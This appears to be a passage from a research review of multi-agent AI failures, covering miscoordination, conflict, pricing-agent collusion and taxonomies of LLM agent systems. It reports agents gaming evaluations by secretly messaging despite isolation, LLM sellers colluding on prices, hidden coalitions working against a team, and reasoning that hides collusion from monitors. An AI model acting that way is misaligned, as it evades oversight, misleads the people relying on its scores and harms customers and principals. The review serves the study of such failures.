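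In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that only miscoordination is a "proper failure", in which agents do not reach their objectives, and that shared protocols and better error handling can address it. They see conflict and collusion as direct consequences of agents maximising their own payoffs, and propose to monitor agents and penalise violations. If the penalty for deviating from the best joint outcome exceeds the most that any agent could gain by deviating, that outcome becomes an equilibrium. In the padding game, any reliably enforced penalty of more than 1 would be enough.

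This argument treats conflict and collusion too much alike. When both companies pad, each gets 2 instead of 3, so their agents fall short of their own objectives, as they do in miscoordination. Colluding agents, by contrast, get what they want at someone else's expense. Not every conflict needs penalties, either. Two hunters who both settle for hare in the Stag Hunt are in conflict by the formal definition, but neither would gain by abandoning a shared hunt, so reassurance that the other will turn up may be enough.

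### Clashes inside one organisation

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers systems in which one organisation controls every agent. Five of its six failure modes come from unreliability: errors spread from agent to agent, messages lose their meaning, agents built on the same model share blind spots, groups converge on a confident mistake, and agents misjudge what others know or intend. Only the sixth, "mixed motive dynamics", depends on the agents having different objectives.

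In the taxonomy's hypothetical example, a retailer tells one agent to keep products in stock and another to avoid tying up money in unsold goods. The stock agent orders enough for three months, so the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent then marks every order as critical. When the cash agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The retailer loses its bulk discounts and suffers both shortages and surpluses.

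Reid and colleagues write that both agents still technically meet their targets. If so, only the retailer has lost, and the fault lies in the targets it set. But shortages should count against the stock agent and surpluses against the cash agent. Both would probably have done better by agreeing on a level of stock, which makes this a conflict as the 2025 taxonomy defines it.

Another of their examples looks similar but has a different cause. One agent orders large numbers of retro games consoles to meet a forecast surge in demand, while another raises the price by 250% and drives customers away. Reid and colleagues attribute this to neither agent considering what the other would do, and sharing their plans might well have prevented it. In the stock and cash example, each agent can already see what the other is doing and uses that knowledge to work around it.

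The comparison suggests a rough test for a company whose agents clash. If sharing all the relevant information stops the clash, the agents were miscoordinating. If it does not, the company probably needs to change the agents' objectives. Rival manufacturers do not have that option because they cannot rewrite each other's agents.

Reid and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that most risks to organisations came from agents that were not capable enough. They expect mixed-motive problems to grow as agents get better at pursuing their individual objectives, which is consistent with the prediction about conflict. They consider the risk of these problems highest in decentralised systems where each agent has its own lasting task, such as systems with one agent per department. The structure of such a system is a clue to its agents' objectives, because the organisation has divided both along the same lines.

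### Schemes that cut across interests

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) classifies failures by how agents' models of the world break down. Each agent pursues a measurable stand-in for its goal, and other agents' actions can make that stand-in diverge from the goal.

In one of his models, several agents share a goal whose value is a constant, a, plus the total of their contributions. If the total exceeds a threshold, the value becomes the constant minus the total. Each agent sees only its own contribution and tries to increase it. With a threshold of 10, five agents that contribute 2 each get a + 10, but if they contribute 3 each, they get a − 15.

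Manheim calls this "accidental steering". It would be miscoordination in the 2025 taxonomy because the agents share a goal, but he also gives overfishing by selfish groups as an example of accidental steering. His "coordination failure" also covers both agents with identical goals and agents whose goals are merely compatible. Suppose two agents divide a resource in proportion to their bids. Each gets half whether they both bid 1 or both bid 6, but the higher bids leave each with 5 less to spend on using it. This waste can occur whether or not they want the same things.

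His other three failure modes involve an opponent that exploits a victim. The opponent may steer the victim towards situations that the victim's model handles badly, feed it false or selective evidence, or tamper directly with its goals or outputs. In one version, the opponent's goal is the exact reverse of the victim's. The grid has no failure mode for this version because neither side can gain without the other losing. Hammond and colleagues would therefore have to treat it as a multi-agent security problem.

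The two schemes also classify the same incident differently. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook for about $24 million. Manheim uses this incident to illustrate accidental steering, while Hammond and colleagues mention it in their discussion of collusion. Accidental steering seems the better description, since a price that nobody will pay helps neither seller.

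Manheim expects many of the failures he describes to be worse for more sophisticated agents, and does not exempt agents with a common goal. The prediction that miscoordination will decline rests on a different assumption, so the two need not conflict. Hammond and colleagues define miscoordination for agents with a clear objective, which greater capability should help them reach. Manheim's agents pursue an imperfect measure of their objective, and more capable agents may optimize that measure further past the point where it stops being useful.

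*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares 40 safety benchmarks using ten categories, one of which is multi-agent risks. This category lists collusion, cascading failures, information leaks, emergent harmful behaviour and coordination failures, but has no separate entry for conflict. The paper cites the 2025 taxonomy for its seven risk factors but does not adopt that taxonomy's division by objectives.

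A scheme that uses interests as a dividing line should separate two coding agents that choose different file formats from the retailer's stock and cash agents. Applying each scheme's definitions to these cases gives the following:

| Scheme | Basis of classification | Different file formats | Stock and cash agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | Agents' objectives and whether cooperation is wanted | Miscoordination | Conflict |
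| Pierucci and colleagues | Whether agents miss their objectives or cause harm by pursuing them | Proper failure | Consequence of maximising payoffs |
| Clifton | Large losses, mainly between parties with mixed motives | Outside the main focus | Cooperation failure, if the losses were large enough |
| Reid and colleagues | How interaction breaks down, with objectives as one cause | Communication failure or deficient theory of mind | Mixed motive dynamics |
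| Manheim | How agents' models fail | Coordination failure | Coordination failure |
| Li and colleagues | Type of hazard | Coordination failure | Coordination failure |

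## When cooperation among agents is the failure

*Collusion* is cooperation among agents that the designer or society does not want. In the taxonomy's grid, it can occur whether the agents' objectives are the same, overlapping or opposed, so measuring how far their interests agree is not enough to identify it. One also has to know how their cooperation affects outsiders, such as the customers in a market or the company overseeing the agents.

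Suppose two sellers each choose between a high price and a low one, with the same payoffs as the purchasing agents in the padding game. The buyers' payoffs are invented for this example:

| Outcome | First seller | Second seller | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the high price | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Only the first charges the low price | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Only the second charges the low price | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
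| Both charge the low price | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

Charging the high price is cooperation among the sellers, just as ordering honestly was cooperation among the purchasing agents. An arbiter who enforces promises would free the purchasing companies from a dilemma, but would help the sellers run a cartel.

The Pareto frontier does not separate the two cases. Even with the buyers included, the outcome where both sellers set high prices is on the frontier, because every other outcome makes at least one seller worse off. The taxonomy can define conflict as an outcome that the parties themselves could improve on, but calling the high prices collusion also requires judging that the buyers' loss matters or that the sellers ought to compete.

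### Two routes to collusion

Collusion can arise when rival sellers gain by not competing. Each seller's agent then serves its own principal well, so aligning the agents more closely with their principals would not help buyers.

Harmful cooperation can also arise when agents with compatible objectives jointly depart from what their principal wants. Suppose a company has one coding agent write a module and another check it for mistakes. The company wants a strict review, but if both agents have goals of their own, such as closing as many tasks as possible, the reviewer may approve whatever the writer submits. This harms the company, so it has a strong reason to find out. The owners of two selling agents that form a cartel have no such reason, which is why stopping a cartel usually takes a regulator.

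Rivals that meet repeatedly can keep prices high without a binding promise. Suppose each seller charges the high price until the other undercuts it, and the low price from then on. A seller that undercuts earns 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 2 instead of 3 in every later round. If the market has at least a 50% chance of continuing after each round, the seller can expect at least one later round on average, so the expected loss is at least as large as the gain and undercutting does not pay.

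Software can strengthen this effect. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) explains that when a program quickly detects and responds to a price cut, the company that made the cut has little time to profit from it. The paper also describes a second mechanism, in which several companies use the same supplier's software. If the software draws on data from all of them, it can coordinate their prices without the companies contacting each other.

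### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for these effects in German petrol prices. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but there is no public record of which stations adopted it. The researchers therefore inferred adoption from sudden changes in four aspects of each station's pricing: how often it changed prices each day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in mid-2017.

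Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, and their margins might have risen anyway. To account for this, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. This works only if a brand's decision affects margins through the software alone. If a brand introduced the software together with a new pricing policy, the estimate would mix the two effects.

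A 2020 working-paper version, listed under Assad, reported that margins in markets with exactly two stations rose by 28% if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did. A later version, which Clark and Ershov summarise, covered markets with two or three stations and put the increase at almost 40% if all of them adopted. The estimated average effect of adoption also changed, from 9% outside monopoly markets in the working paper to about 15% in the later version. The published paper confirms that margins in these small markets increased only if every station adopted, but the size of the effect is less certain.

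This pattern is the main evidence that the software weakened competition. If the programs had merely predicted demand better, a station without competitors should have gained too. Clark and Ershov also report that once all stations in a market had adopted, each became more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut with its own, but no more likely to follow an increase. Responding to cuts this quickly removes most of the gain from undercutting. This behavior does not show that anyone planned the result, and one cannot tell from the data whether competing stations used the same software.

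### Language models as sellers

Researchers have recently put language models in charge of simulated companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Fish and co-authors in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated part of the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that one of two prompts led to significantly higher prices and profits than the other, though neither told the agents to collude. The results were further from monopoly levels than those with GPT-4.

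How much colluding agents raise prices depends heavily on the model. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of agents that valued future profits raised prices by 57% with GPT-5-mini and 22% with DeepSeek-R1. Prices dropped when the agents valued only immediate profit, as expected from the undercutting calculation.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets*, tested the system of monitoring and penalties from *Institutional AI*. They used a Cournot market, where companies compete by choosing how much to produce, and based it on a 2024 experiment by Lin and co-authors with two firms and two products. In that experiment, the price of a product was 100 minus half its total output, and a firm could make at most 100 units in total. In the version where each firm made a different product more cheaply, its unit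 costs were 40 for one product and 50 for the other. One can work out what the firms earn per round:

| | Output of cheaper product, per firm | Output of other product, per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms compete (Nash equilibrium) | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| Each makes only its cheaper product | 60 | 0 | 70 | 1,800 |
| Each makes equal amounts of both | 30 | 30 | 70 | 1,500 |

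The firms gain most by dividing the market so that each has a monopoly on one product. A firm that broke this arrangement by making 20 units of the other's product would gain 200 in that round but lose 356 in each later round if the two went back to competing.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompt banned collusion and market division. In the third, a public "governance graph" specified when a firm would receive a warning, a fine or a suspension, and how it could regain good standing. A program without a language model checked outputs for signs of collusion, and another applied the penalties. Fines rose from 35% to 100% of a firm's profit for the round.

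They ran each condition 90 times, divided equally among six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairings used one model for both firms and three mixed two models. The researchers rated each run from 0, for no evidence of collusion, to 4, for severe collusion:

| Condition | Average rating | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
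| Governance graph | 1.82 | 5.6% |

Compared with no rules, the graph lowered the average rating by 1.28 points (about 1.28 standard deviations), and the rating fell in all six pairings. The written ban had inconsistent effects, lowering Grok-4 Fast's average from 3.20 to 2.40 but raising GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that, to deter collusion, a penalty multiplied by the probability of incurring it should be at least as large as the extra profit. In the example above, the extra profit is 356 and the lowest fine takes 630 of a colluding firm's 1,800. That is enough if the fine is certain, but not if the firm has only a 50% chance of paying it. Of the 90 governed runs, 81 involved at least one warning, fine or other enforcement action, so the agents did not simply comply from the start.

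The ratings measure the concentration and specialisation of production, which are also among the main triggers for penalties. The experiment therefore shows that the agents responded to penalties for dividing the market, but not that customers got competitive prices. If each firm made 30 units of both products, the price would be as high as under market division and both firms would earn more than by competing. The run would still be rated 0, even if the monitoring program flagged the two firms' outputs as suspiciously similar.

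Other experiments found different effects from written bans. Garra found that a warning in the prompt lowered prices, though they stayed above the competitive level. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, asking the agents to avoid tacit collusion lowered prices sharply. These experiments used different models, prompts and markets, so a company cannot assume that a ban that worked in one setting will work in another. Changing the incentives had a stronger effect than written bans in both experiments that compared the two. In Garra's experiment, a charge for expected legal damages brought prices close to the competitive level, and a new competitor pushed them below the level expected with that competitor in the market.

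Using different models does not reliably prevent collusion either. In the Cournot market, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that a larger model can set a high price that a smaller one then follows.

Reading the agents' stated reasoning is also not enough. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in markets with two and three firms. The most collusive model accurately reported its cooperative intent, but its stated reasoning did not reflect how it reached its prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its decisions also kept prices above the competitive level, so an overseer who looked only for dishonest explanations would have missed it.

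### Secret coalitions in cooperative teams

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies collusion against a principal. The agents allocate software tasks, schedule hospital patients or arrange meetings, and each makes some of the decisions that determine the team's total score. The researchers instruct some agents to form a secret coalition and maximise its reward, and usually give the coalition a private channel.

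They describe a coalition member's objective as a mixture, much as Hao and colleagues do with payoffs, with weight 1 − λ on the team's score and λ on the coalition's hidden objective. λ only describes how strongly the instructions turn the agents away from the team, and the agents do not calculate it.

Nakamura and colleagues measure collusion in two ways. First, a language model, GPT-5.4 in most tests, rates the agents' messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. Second, the researchers use the agents' actions to calculate each agent's *regret*, meaning how much more reward it could have earned by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of nonmembers minus the average regret of members. If two members could each have earned 1 more and the four other agents could each have earned 3 more, the coalition's advantage is 2.

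In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models and compared each with a control in which all messages were public. When they told two agents to maximise their joint reward, the coalition's advantage rose for 15 models. The rating of the messages rose by at least one point for the same number of models, but the two measures were almost unrelated. Some agents planned to collude but chose actions that did not carry out the plan, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Someone who read only the messages would have overestimated these agents' success and could have missed coalitions that gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious.

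An agent's job also affected how much harm it could do. In the hospital, one agent distributes supplies to all departments. When coalitions that included this agent set out to lower the team's score, the team lost 16–30% of the range between the worst and best scores, compared with 4–9% for ordinary teams. Coalitions of department agents did less harm because they had fewer ways to affect the others.

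Nakamura and colleagues also gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel but no hidden objective. They say most models showed a propensity to collude, but the evidence is weak. The pair's advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, and about half would show an increase by chance. The average increase was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may not have affected the agents' actions.

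The effect on messages was more reliable, with an average increase of 0.51 points and an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. But this increase may partly reflect ordinary teamwork. In one private message, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and asks its partner not to duplicate the work, which a manager might want. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another channel. They did find a significant increase in advantage for GPT-4.1-mini in a larger test, but they had chosen that model because it showed a large effect in the first test.

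### Agents from one developer

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages during an evaluation in July 2026. Those with impossible tasks shared the goal of getting a passing score anyway, and by working together the agents achieved things they could not have achieved alone.

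The incident fits the idea of collusion against a principal, because the agents cooperated when OpenAI had intended to keep them apart, and they did so for a purpose OpenAI did not share. It was not collusion between rival companies, since all the agents came from one developer. Nakamura and colleagues cite it as an example of agents colluding to pursue a secondary objective.

The taxonomy's grid fits evaluations less well, because it limits collusion to settings where people want agents to compete. An evaluation is more like an exam, where candidates need not compete but may not confer. The broader definition covers evaluations because it requires only that someone does not want the agents to cooperate.

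The agents achieved some things only by working together. Describing the incident as many separate failures of agent-principal alignment would leave that out, even though each agent did want a score it had not earned. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask separately whether instances of a model colluded and whether the agent deceived people.

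### Telling collusion from useful cooperation

Suppose the five purchasing agents exchange messages and then each order 1,000 parts. If each company needs 1,000, the agents have stopped padding their orders and the supplier can plan its production. If each company needs 1,500 and the agents are holding back to force the price down, they are running a buyers' cartel. The orders are the same in both cases, and the messages may be too.

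Competition authorities have traditionally looked for explicit communication between companies. Clark and Ershov argue that this leaves a gap, because pricing programs can keep prices high without such communication. Under the laws of most jurisdictions, a company that adopts such a program on its own commits no offence.

Comparing prices with a competitive benchmark avoids the need to find an agreement, but requires good estimates of costs and demand. High margins can also have causes other than collusion. For example, software may help a company charge more to customers who are willing to pay more.

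Some economists therefore propose to examine the pricing rules themselves. A program's code may specify how it responds to a rival's price cut, which people rarely write down. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could also test programs in simulated markets before companies use them, and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. Testing would suit language models, whose pricing rules are not written in code. But vigorous competitors also answer a price cut with one of their own, so a test would have to check whether the programs return to the high price afterwards.

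In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition, suggested two further changes to consider if evidence of algorithmic collusion grew. Where prohibited conduct had occurred, companies could be required to prove that their algorithms did not contribute to it, and the law could be extended to outside suppliers of pricing software. These changes would make it easier to assign responsibility but would not settle which conduct to prohibit.

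In a 2026 survey summarised by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, Idowu and co-authors call the difficulty of separating harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation the "boundary problem". They consider how measures against human collusion, such as sanctions, audits and leniency for those who report it, might apply to AI agents. They warn that it may be hard to tell which agent is responsible and that agents' identities are not fixed. A fine or suspension has little effect if the offender can return under another name.

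An organisation that runs its own team of agents has some advantages over a regulator, because it sets the team's objective and can usually read private channels. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing a coalition's private messages and checking agents' claims each significantly reduced collusion, and neither requires banning useful conversation. They also recommend stricter access controls or independent checks for powerful agents, such as the one that distributes hospital supplies. But their metric for the coalition's advantage assumes that the auditor already knows which agents belong to it, and a company that suspected collusion would first have to identify those agents.

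## How surveys of language-model agents classify the same systems

Surveys of agents built on language models classify systems mostly by each agent's job and the channels between agents. Labels such as "cooperative" and "competitive" often describe how agents behave towards one another without specifying whom they work for, even though the words sound like statements about interests.

### What the labels record

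Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents*, separate a system's communication structure, meaning its network of channels, from its communication paradigm, meaning the style of exchange. They list four structures. The last column applies each one to a company's coding agents:

| Structure | How messages travel | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Layered | Within a level or between neighbouring levels | Planners pass work to programmers, who pass it to testers |
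| Decentralised | Directly from agent to agent | Any programmer can ask any other about a function |
| Centralised | Through one agent or a small central group | A coordinator assigns modules and collects reports |
| Shared message pool | Agents post to a common store and subscribe to what concerns their role | Testers see every finished module but not the design discussions |

Guo and colleagues also list three paradigms. Cooperative agents work towards a shared goal, and competitive agents pursue their own goals, which may conflict. Debating agents defend their answers and criticise the others', which helps them reach a consensus or a better solution. Unlike the first two, debate is not defined by the agents' goals, so two agents that argue over a design may both want the best one, or each may want to win.

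A year earlier, *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had divided interactions into "cooperative interaction for complementarity" and "adversarial interaction for advancement". Both names describe how the interaction improves the joint result. Cooperating agents make up for gaps in one another's skills, while adversaries push one another towards better answers. Xi and colleagues write that, whatever the mode of interaction, the agents "collectively strive toward a shared objective", so even the adversaries have the same goal.

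*Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025) uses three types: cooperation, competition and *coopetition*, in which agents work together on some tasks and compete on others. It applies these labels to the channels between agents instead of to whole systems. If two agents argue before a judge, the channel between the debaters is competitive, while the judge's channels to each of them are cooperative. This is more precise than labelling the whole system, which would have the same problem as calling Capture the Flag simply "competitive".

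Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, define a multi-agent system by its agents, environment, communication protocol, network and collaboration policies. Unlike the definition of a game, this definition does not include payoffs. They call the arrangement of links and decision-making authority "orchestration", which may be centralised, distributed or hybrid. They compare 12 well-known frameworks and classify 11 as cooperative. The exception, GPT-Bargaining, has centralised orchestration, but so do two of the cooperative frameworks.

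These surveys often discuss the same systems, so their labels are directly comparable. In a debate method from Du et al. (2023), each agent sees the other agents' answers and reconsiders its own if they differ. MetaGPT gives agents roles from a software company, such as product manager, architect and engineer.

| Survey | Du and co-authors' debate | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Adversarial interaction | Ordered cooperation |
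| Guo and colleagues | Debate to reach a consensus | Shared message pool |
| Qi and colleagues | Competitive interaction | Cooperative interaction, hybrid orchestration |

The labels for MetaGPT describe different features of one design, all of which an engineer could check in the code. Its agents work in a fixed order, post their messages to a common store, and follow central procedures while carrying out their own tasks. The labels for the debate are harder to reconcile. If the agents reach the right consensus, they have all succeeded, but "competitive" suggests that one agent's success is another's failure.

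### Definitions with a common goal built in

Some authors define multi-agent systems as having a common goal. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes them as agents that coordinate and communicate "to accomplish a common goal". Tran and colleagues similarly describe agents as "sharing a common objective or set of objectives".

Under these definitions, the five purchasing agents are a multi-agent system only if they share a goal. Agents usually share some goal, and here all five manufacturers want the supplier to stay in business. But knowing this does not help predict that the agents will pad their orders.

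Older definitions are often broader. *Agent-Based Modeling of Systems of Systems* (2026) says that, in the usual view, agents' objectives may be "personal or collective". It also quotes Jacques Ferber's definition, in which individual objectives, or even a survival function, can drive an agent. Hao and colleagues cite a 2008 textbook by Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown, which allows for agents with divergent interests or information.

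Tran and colleagues allow for competition and distinguish it from cooperation in symbols. Let oᵢ be the objective of agent i and O the system's set of goals. Under cooperation, O is the union of all the agents' objectives. Under competition, O is the set of those objectives, and no two are the same.

These formulas do not separate the two cases. The objectives of any group of agents, even enemies, can be combined into one set. Agents can also have different objectives without being in conflict. In one of Tran and colleagues' examples of cooperation, agents for writing, translation and research help to produce an academic text. Conversely, two agents with the same instruction, "win the prize", are in conflict if only one can win it. Tran and colleagues' verbal definition of competition is better because it includes the possibility that the agents' goals clash.

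Hao and colleagues come closest to a classification by interests. They represent each agent's objective as a payoff and sort systems as cooperative, competitive or mixed-motive by how far the objectives align. Qi and colleagues also define cooperation and competition by objectives, but they count objectives that only partly conflict as competitive. Their examples of competition include debate, bargaining, bidding in auctions and the overuse of a shared resource. In all of these except debate, the parties can really want different things.

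*LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) extends the idea to people who work alongside agents. Its definition of competition allows participants to pursue their own goals even at the expense of collective results, but also calls for mechanisms that keep "the overall goals of the system" intact. This makes sense if one party sets those goals, but when the participants are rival companies, someone first has to decide whose goals count as the system's.

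Sander and colleagues classify communication protocols instead of whole systems. These protocols are the rules agents follow when they exchange messages. They compare nine protocols by five properties. The property closest to a question about principals is "counterparty", which records whether a protocol connects an agent to another agent, to a tool or data source, or to both. It does not record whether the other agent works for the same company.

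The table summarises the seven surveys. Its last two columns concern the categories that each one uses:

| Survey | Main labels | Definition or description of the agents' goals | Do the labels record principals? | Do they allow for different interests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Cooperative, adversarial | "a shared objective" in every mode | No | Only as a means to the shared objective |
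| Guo and colleagues | Three paradigms, four structures | Agents work together as people do in groups | No, only roles such as opponent or judge | Yes, under "competitive" |
| Tran and colleagues | Cooperation, competition, coopetition; peer-to-peer, centralised, distributed | "a common objective or set of objectives" | No, only which agents share a channel | Yes, under competition and coopetition |
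| *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* | Competition and coopetition, among others | Own goals, kept compatible with those of the system | No | Yes |
| Hao and colleagues | Cooperative, competitive, mixed-motive | Each agent has its own payoffs | No, only the agents' payoffs | Yes, in two of the three classes |
| Qi and colleagues | Role, communication, orchestration, interaction | Collaboration is "goal-oriented" | No | Yes, as one kind of interaction |
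| Sander and colleagues | Five properties of protocols | "a common goal" | No, only whether the other party is an agent | No |

None of these schemes has a category for the principal, although Xi and colleagues note that computer scientists adopted the idea of an agent so that programs could act on users' behalf. One likely reason for the omission is that most of the systems these surveys discuss each came from a single research group or company, so everyone involved already knew whose agents they were.

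### Why a debate is not a conflict of interests

Suppose a software company has a bug and two possible repairs, A and B. One agent argues for A and another for B, and a third agent chooses between them. Only A works. The company gets 1 if the judge chooses A and 0 otherwise. The debaters' payoffs depend on what the company rewards:

| Judge's choice | Company | Debaters, if rewarded for winning | Debaters, if rewarded for a correct choice |
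|---|---|---|---|
| Repair A | 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Repair B | 0 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The debaters have opposed interests if the company rewards winning and identical interests if it rewards a correct choice. Their arguments may look the same under either reward until the second debater discovers that B fails. It will then concede if it is rewarded for a correct choice, but if it is rewarded for winning, it will keep arguing for B without mentioning the failure.

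In both cases the only principal is the company, which wants a repair that works. If it rewards winning, it does so to give each debater a reason to look for the other's mistakes. The company uses the debaters' opposition as a tool, just as a company does when it has one agent test another's code.

Many debate systems may not create opposed payoffs. Telling a language model to argue for B gives it a role, but not necessarily the objective of B winning. In Du and co-authors' method, agents have no fixed side to defend, because they can change their answers as they see the others'. "Competitive" can therefore describe an instruction, an agent's objective or a relation between principals, and none of these implies another.

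Hao and colleagues classify debate systems as competitive. In one of their case studies, SWE-Debate, agents defend and criticise possible software repairs over three rounds before another component weighs the evidence. Hao and colleagues describe this as a non-cooperative game that reaches a "globally optimal equilibrium". But players in a non-cooperative game can still have common interests, because the term only rules out binding agreements. For example, two coding agents that must pick the same file format are also playing a non-cooperative game.

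If the debaters' interests were opposed, no outcome could be better for both of them. The improvement is in the repair, which benefits the party that wants the software fixed. Tran and colleagues make the same point when they write that competition in a debate can still serve the collective goal.

The right way to fix a failed debate also depends on the debaters' objectives. Xi and colleagues warn that a group may converge on a wrong answer that every agent is convinced is right. If the agents all wanted the correct answer, they made a shared mistake, and better evidence or a more varied set of models may help. If they agreed because each wanted to finish quickly, they colluded against the company, which needs to change what it rewards.

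Coopetition covers equally different relationships. Tran and colleagues apply the term to negotiations between agents that care about different issues and can trade concessions, and also to *mixture-of-experts* models, in which a gate selects the specialised parts best suited to each input. Those parts compete for selection but belong to one model with one developer, whereas negotiating agents may act for separate parties, each of which could leave the negotiation.

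An agent can also simulate a party without acting on its behalf. Xi and colleagues describe a project that trained nine agents to stand in for the justices of the US Supreme Court and predicted rulings by majority vote. The agents may disagree as the justices do, but no justice depends on them to win a case. Their principal is the researcher, who wants accurate predictions. Similarly, the werewolves and villagers in a simulation of the party game Werewolf have opposed goals, but one researcher may run both sides to study how they behave.

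### Four systems under both classifications

Four systems show how far the two classifications can differ. The first is the company's debate over its bug. The second comes from an experiment that Tran and colleagues describe, in which two agents run restaurants and compete for 50 customers. Each agent learns about its rival's menu, customers and feedback from the previous day. Both agents work for the researchers in the experiment, but suppose that each works for a different restaurant owner.

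The number of customers is fixed, so each restaurant can gain one only if the other loses one. The owners' interests are still not opposed, because they care about money. Suppose each restaurant charges $20 and serves 25 people, so each takes in $500. If one cuts its price to $18 and attracts 30 customers, it takes in $540 and the other takes in $400. If both cut their prices to $18, they serve 25 people each and take in $450. The owners face the same dilemma as the purchasing agents, and both would gain by keeping prices high at their customers' expense. Someone who took "competitive" to mean opposed interests would not look for collusion here.

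The remaining two systems have identical networks. In one, a freight company has six depots, each with an agent that plans deliveries and exchanges messages directly with the other five. The agent in Leeds asks the agent in York to carry a load in a half-empty lorry. This would cost the York depot $20 and save the Leeds depot $50, so the company gains $30 if York accepts. Neither agent has a reason to misreport its figure if both aim only to reduce the company's costs.

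Suppose each depot belongs to a different company. The agents can use the same software, send the same request and swap the same loads. But York will want at least $20 for the detour, and Leeds will pay no more than $50. To get a better price, York may claim the detour would cost $40, while Leeds may claim it would save only $25. If each believes the other and neither gives way, the lorry leaves half-empty and the companies lose a joint gain of $30.

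| System | Architecture labels | Principals | Principals' interests | A failure to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate over a bug | Debate or competitive | One software company | Common | The debaters agree on a faulty repair |
| Two restaurants | Competitive | Two owners | Mixed | A price war, or prices that stay too high for customers |
| Freight network, one owner | Decentralised, cooperative | One freight company | Common | Two depots send lorries for the same load |
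| Freight network, six owners | Decentralised, cooperative or coopetition | Six freight companies | Mixed | Agents misreport their costs and useful swaps fall through |

The label "competitive" covers both the debate and the restaurants, although only the restaurants have principals with conflicting interests. Both freight networks count as "decentralised", but only the one with six owners needs a way to set prices and discourage false reports. The one with a single owner might need these too if its owner rewarded each agent for its own depot's results, as the retailer did with its stock and cash agents.

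The cases in the table that share a label could be separated by asking whether one principal can still lose from another's gain when the agents do their jobs perfectly. The debate and the single-owner freight network each have only one principal, so this cannot happen. The restaurant owners and the six freight companies can each lose this way, so their agents' designers have to consider bargaining and trust.

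### The case for architecture labels

A designer can usually tell how a system is structured from its code and message logs, but can seldom tell from them what the principals want. Structure is therefore the more practical basis for classifying hundreds of published systems.

Sander and colleagues accepted a property for their classification only if its possible values did not overlap and covered every protocol. They rejected "simplicity", for example, because they could find no clear boundary between simple and complicated protocols. The principals' interests would also be unsuitable, because they are not a property of the protocol. The same protocol can connect the depots of one freight company or of six.

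Protocols differ in how well they let an agent establish who it is dealing with. The Agent Network Protocol, one of the nine in the sample, has an identity layer for authentication and encryption. Such a layer could matter a great deal to a freight company that receives requests from strangers. A label for how well a protocol establishes identity would also fit a taxonomy of protocols better than a label for interests.

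Structure also affects how much communication a system needs. With five agents, a centralised network needs four two-way channels, while a network that connects every pair needs ten. With 20 agents, the numbers are 19 and 190. If every agent sends long reports to all the others, the text the models must process grows quickly with the number of agents. Centralisation reduces the number of channels but gives one agent more to read, and the whole system may stop if that agent fails. Qi and colleagues conclude that no single arrangement is best for every task.

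How the agents are arranged also affects how errors spread. Suppose five agents work in sequence, each has a 5% chance of introducing a serious error, and nobody catches it. The chance of a sound result is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If three agents instead answer the same question separately and each is right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. This assumes that their mistakes are independent, which is unlikely if all three use the same model.

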